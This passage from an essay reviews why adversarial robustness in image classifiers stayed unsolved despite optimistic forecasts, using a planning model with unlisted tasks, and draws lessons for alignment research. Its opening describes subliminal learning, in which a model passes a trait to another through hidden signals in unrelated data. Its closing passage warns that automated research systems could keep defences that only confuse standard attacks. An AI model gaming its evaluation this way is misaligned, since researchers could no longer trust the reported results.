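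Another possibly related phenomenon is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that looks unrelated to that trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a model can acquire a preference for owls from number sequences written by a model that has it, as long as both started from the same base model. The signal is invisible to people, like an adversarial perturbation. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three such preferences between two different base models, whereas networks of several architectures learned from Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations. The hidden signal therefore looks more like a trace of one model's internal workings than a pattern in language itself.

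## How long a solution was expected to take and how long it has taken

Researchers turned to language models before anyone had solved the original problem with photographs. The early optimists gave no date for a solution, so nobody can say by how many years they were wrong. Many people in AI safety apparently saw no need for a date. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable. Numerical forecasts exist from 2021, three years after researchers began to ask whether robustness reduces accuracy.

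### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people forecast for prize money. Entrants predicted the best score for each June from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos). *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, a 2024 essay, compares that year's forecasts with the results.

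| Benchmark | June 2022, forecast | June 2022, result | June 2024, forecast | June 2024, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |

(The 2024 forecasts may be off by a point or so, since Steinhardt himself gave 31% for MATH.)

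In 2022, robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe. By 2024, video recognition, an ordinary capability, had also fallen short, by 5.5 points. The two language benchmarks were far ahead of the forecasts and the two visual ones were behind, so whether a benchmark beat its forecast may have had little to do with safety.

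The robustness forecast was also only slightly off. The 2022 result was near the low end of the range that entrants thought 90% likely, while the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside it. Over the next two years, the shortfall in robustness grew from 3.8 to 7.3 points. Even the best network of 2025, at 74.97%, was 6 points below the forecast for June 2024.

The forecasters expected progress to slow. The record had risen by about 11 points a year between 2018 and 2020, and they expected it to rise by about 5 a year between 2022 and 2024. It actually rose by 3.6 a year. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question.

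None of this shows what people expected before the reframing, because by August 2021 an entrant could have read Tsipras and colleagues on the tradeoff, Schmidt and colleagues on the need for more data, and Ilyas and colleagues on fragile features. At most, the contest suggests that knowing about a previously unforeseen subproblem doesn't make it easy to predict how long the remaining work will take.

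### A trend that pointed to 90%

Carlini describes a similar disappointment in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave at the Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024. He showed a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. When Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, the scores had been rising roughly in a straight line, which made him fairly optimistic. Extending the line to 2024 gave about 90%.

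He drew the chart on a logit scale, which keeps a trend line from passing 100%. On this scale, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer, $a/(1-a)$ for an accuracy $a$, by the same factor every year. As a rough check against the yearly records, the best score rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 65.87% in 2020, which raised the odds from 0.79 to 1.93, a factor of about 2.45. At the same rate, the odds would have reached 11.6 by 2024, or an accuracy of 92%. The actual record in 2024 was 73.71%, or odds of 2.8.

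Carlini calls this a plateau, which is a bit strong. The record barely moved between 2020 and 2022, then rose by about 7 points in two years once researchers had tens of millions of good synthetic images. If the odds kept growing at their average pace since 2020, the record would pass 90% around 2037. But that is another line through two points, and it deserves no more trust than the first one did. (Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law puts the ceiling at about 90% in any case.)

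The early trend line was misleading because most of the rise came from training on extra images and then making the network much larger. Those were the easiest gains available, and repeating them took far more images and computing power each time, which a chart of scores against dates doesn't show.

### A task missing from the plan

Project planners have a standard way to turn guesses about separate tasks into a forecast for the whole. In three-point estimation, also called PERT, the planner gives each task an optimistic time $o$, a likely time $m$ and a pessimistic time $p$. The usual formulas for the mean and standard deviation are

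$$\mu = \frac{o + 4m + p}{6}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{p - o}{6}$$

When a project's tasks run one after another, their mean durations add up to the project's mean duration. If the durations are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up.

Suppose a research plan has three tasks, and the planner estimates 0.5, 1 and 3 years for each. Each task then has a mean of 1.25 years and a standard deviation of 0.42. The whole plan has a mean of 3.75 years and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.42^2} \approx 0.72$, so the planner would be fairly confident of finishing in two to five and a half years.

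Now suppose the project has a 50% chance of also needing a six-year task that nobody has listed. This adds $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ years to the mean and $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6^2 = 9$ to the variance. The mean becomes 6.75 years and the standard deviation about 3.1, with nearly all of the variance coming from the unlisted task.

A cautious planner might try to allow for surprises by widening the ranges on the listed tasks:

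| Plan | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Three listed tasks | 3.75 | 0.72 |
| Ranges widened evenly, to 0 and 3.5 years | 3.75 | 1.01 |
| Pessimistic time raised from 3 to 5 years | 4.75 | 1.30 |
| Original ranges plus a 50% chance of the unlisted task | 6.75 | 3.09 |

If the unlisted task is necessary, the project takes about 9.75 years. That is more than eight standard deviations above the mean of the original plan, and nearly four above the mean of the plan with the longer pessimistic times. Widening the ranges evenly doesn't change the mean. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out, so the range for the total is narrower than the individual ranges suggest.

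The planner could get the mean right by raising every pessimistic time to nine years, but would have no reason to give that estimate for tasks that look like a year's work. The forecast would also treat 6.75 years as a typical outcome, when the project will take either about 4 years or about 10 and almost never anything in between.

The widened forecast also underestimates the remaining time when early tasks go well. If the first two tasks finish on schedule, the plan with nine-year pessimistic times has 2.25 years left on average, but the true expected time is 4.25 years. Finishing two listed tasks may do nothing to rule out the unlisted one, so a team can meet every milestone and still have years of work left.

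The forecaster Eli Lifland, who entered Steinhardt's contest, recommends a better remedy in *Personal forecasting retrospective*. On another platform, too many outcomes had fallen in the far tails of his numerical forecasts. He suggests adding a component with a low weight and a very wide spread to allow for unknown unknowns. The 50% chance of a six-year task in the example serves the same purpose. Even a 20% chance of that task would raise the standard deviation from 0.72 to 2.5 years. The probability and length are hard to choose, and a planner can only take them from the history of similar projects.

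### Why progress was slow

The real delay has several plausible causes, some of which fit the timing better than others, whereas one missing task explains the whole delay in the example.

Schwinn and colleagues mostly blame the way researchers worked. They argue that researchers focused narrowly on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, which led to many ad hoc defences that gave later work no solid foundation. Simple checks could have exposed faulty tests. An attack with more computing power should do better than the same attack with less, and an attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should always succeed, since it can replace the picture with a different one.

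In his talk, Carlini describes a defence published in 2024 at a leading computer security conference that had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When he ran its developers' own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that helps the network must be pushing in the wrong direction, so he changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%. *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* (Casper, 2024) describes the whole decade as a game of cat and mouse in which new attacks quickly broke each new defence.

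The wasted effort must have slowed the field, but it doesn't explain why the record rose more slowly after 2020. From that year on, researchers could use AutoAttack and RobustBench to test ordinary adversarially trained networks fairly reliably, so progress should have sped up if bad testing had been the main obstacle. Weak attacks don't explain the earlier rise either, because the RobustBench leaderboard scores all the networks by the same standard.

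A shift in research attention to language models may have made the later gains smaller, but it didn't start the slowdown. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests that AI research moved from images and video to language models in 2022, which may have left visual tasks with fewer resources than forecasters had expected. The split in the contest results fits this explanation well. However, the record had already stalled before 2022, and it started rising again in 2023, when interest in language models was enormous.

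Carlini suggests that the target may have been too hard, since it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network and can alter every pixel. Bartoldson and colleagues' check of the attacked images gives this some support. Without the images that people also misread, the 2024 record would have come close to the 81% that forecasters expected, though they were predicting the ordinary score, so this doesn't make them right. But a demanding target can't be the whole explanation either. Carlini himself points out that any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, and the network also failed on many images that remained recognisable.

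Of the subproblems missing from the 2017 plan, the need for more data is the most likely to have delayed the work. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to bring robustness, and larger networks did help, but they didn't plan for the possibility that 50,000 photographs were far too few for their methods. Schmidt and colleagues raised this in 2018, and the biggest gains since then have come from extra photographs and synthetic images.

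There is weaker evidence that the conflict between accuracy and robustness delayed a solution. If classifying photographs required a steep tradeoff, the most robust networks should have become less accurate on clean images, but they became more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features may well be right about why networks are vulnerable, but it has so far helped less with making them robust, since none of the record networks was based on a new way of specifying which patterns a network may use.

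### Whether the reframing made the work longer

From the reframing of 2018 and 2019, researchers mostly learned that the project was always going to be long; the new theory added few requirements. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was already easy to fool in 2017, before anyone had proved a theorem about the tradeoff. If nobody had asked about data, researchers would probably have spent longer enlarging networks and training them on the same 50,000 photographs.

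The reframing changed what counted as a solution. Accepting some loss of clean accuracy made a solution easier to reach, but requiring a network to use only patterns that people would approve of made it much harder, because nobody can write down which patterns those are.

Belief in an unavoidable tradeoff may also have slowed progress, because researchers who regard a loss as inevitable have less reason to check whether it is. Wu and colleagues' transformer was both more accurate and more robust with a lower TRADES weight than the usual one. But earlier networks, trained on less data, did gain robustness from the higher weights, so it's hard to know how much time was lost, if any.

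### Signs before 2018

Two findings hinted that the problem went beyond flaws in particular networks. The same altered image often fooled networks of different designs, which suggests a shared cause. By the end of 2017, adversarial training had also already lowered accuracy on unaltered images in two datasets.

These signs are clearer in hindsight. Networks might also have shared mistakes because they were all too linear, and Mądry and colleagues could reasonably attribute the lost accuracy to networks that were too small. A careful reader in 2017 could have doubted that a fix was close, but would have struggled to say what question researchers were missing.

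The history of computer security gave researchers good reason to put a high probability on work they hadn't listed, even if they couldn't name the hidden subproblem. Security researchers were used to problems that lasted for decades because attackers kept adapting. Rando and colleagues trace the field back to attacks in 2004 on spam filters, which used much simpler models. Schwinn and colleagues compare the record on neural networks to the long contest between malware and the defences against it.

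### What one case can support

Adversarial robustness is a narrow task with a public score, and it remains unsolved after thousands of papers. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because it isn't a randomly chosen research problem. People discuss it because progress was slow.

MATH, from the same contest, is a counterexample. It looked hard in 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, and Steinhardt expected slow progress. Three years later the best score was 87.9%. Plans can leave out shortcuts as well as obstacles. When Steinhardt reviewed a forecast he made for MATH in 2022, he noticed he had forgotten that future models would learn from more data as well as being larger. The invented plan should therefore also include some chance of an unlisted shortcut, which would lower the mean but widen the spread further.

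This case gives safety researchers a reason to be suspicious of any alignment forecast that doesn't set aside time for tasks nobody has listed. They can't use the length of the delay in this case to decide how much time to add. Schwinn and colleagues recommend splitting the robustness of language models into smaller problems that researchers can measure, such as one kind of harm at a time. This should make progress easier to see, but it won't show whether the list of smaller problems is complete.

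Carlini thinks that alignment researchers have a harder problem and maybe less time. He advises them to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples. Some current projects do require it. Rando and colleagues describe efforts to build models that stay safe even after an attacker retrains them. That attacker can do everything an ordinary attacker can, and also change the model itself.

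Carlini says that language models might turn out to be much easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect. An image classifier can take in a million continuous values, whereas a text consists of perhaps a thousand words from a limited vocabulary, so an attacker has fewer changes to choose from. He worries more that nobody would know if a defence worked. He says he can check an image defence in two days, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

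### Whether AI-run research has changed the pace

A forecast based on this history assumes that people will keep doing the research at roughly the same speed. AI systems that run experiments themselves could make progress much faster than such a forecast predicts. The public scores on CIFAR-10 don't show a speedup yet. In April 2026 the leading network on RobustBench was still the one from 2024, and the higher scores researchers have since reported elsewhere are at most a few points better. The record may have moved little only because nobody has directed much automated research at it.

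The problem looks well suited to automation, because the pictures are tiny, much of the code is public and a program does the scoring. But the scoring is also the weak point, because a system that tries thousands of defences and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to select any that merely confuse the standard attacks. Many human researchers made the same mistake. Automated research would have to put as much effort into breaking defences as into building them.

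Faster experiments also speed up some parts of a project more than others. If AI made the three listed tasks in the invented plan ten times faster but left the possible six-year task unchanged, the expected total would fall from 6.75 years to about 3.4, nearly all of it from the unlisted task. A larger reduction would require AI systems that can identify the missing question early, or answer it quickly once somebody has asked it.
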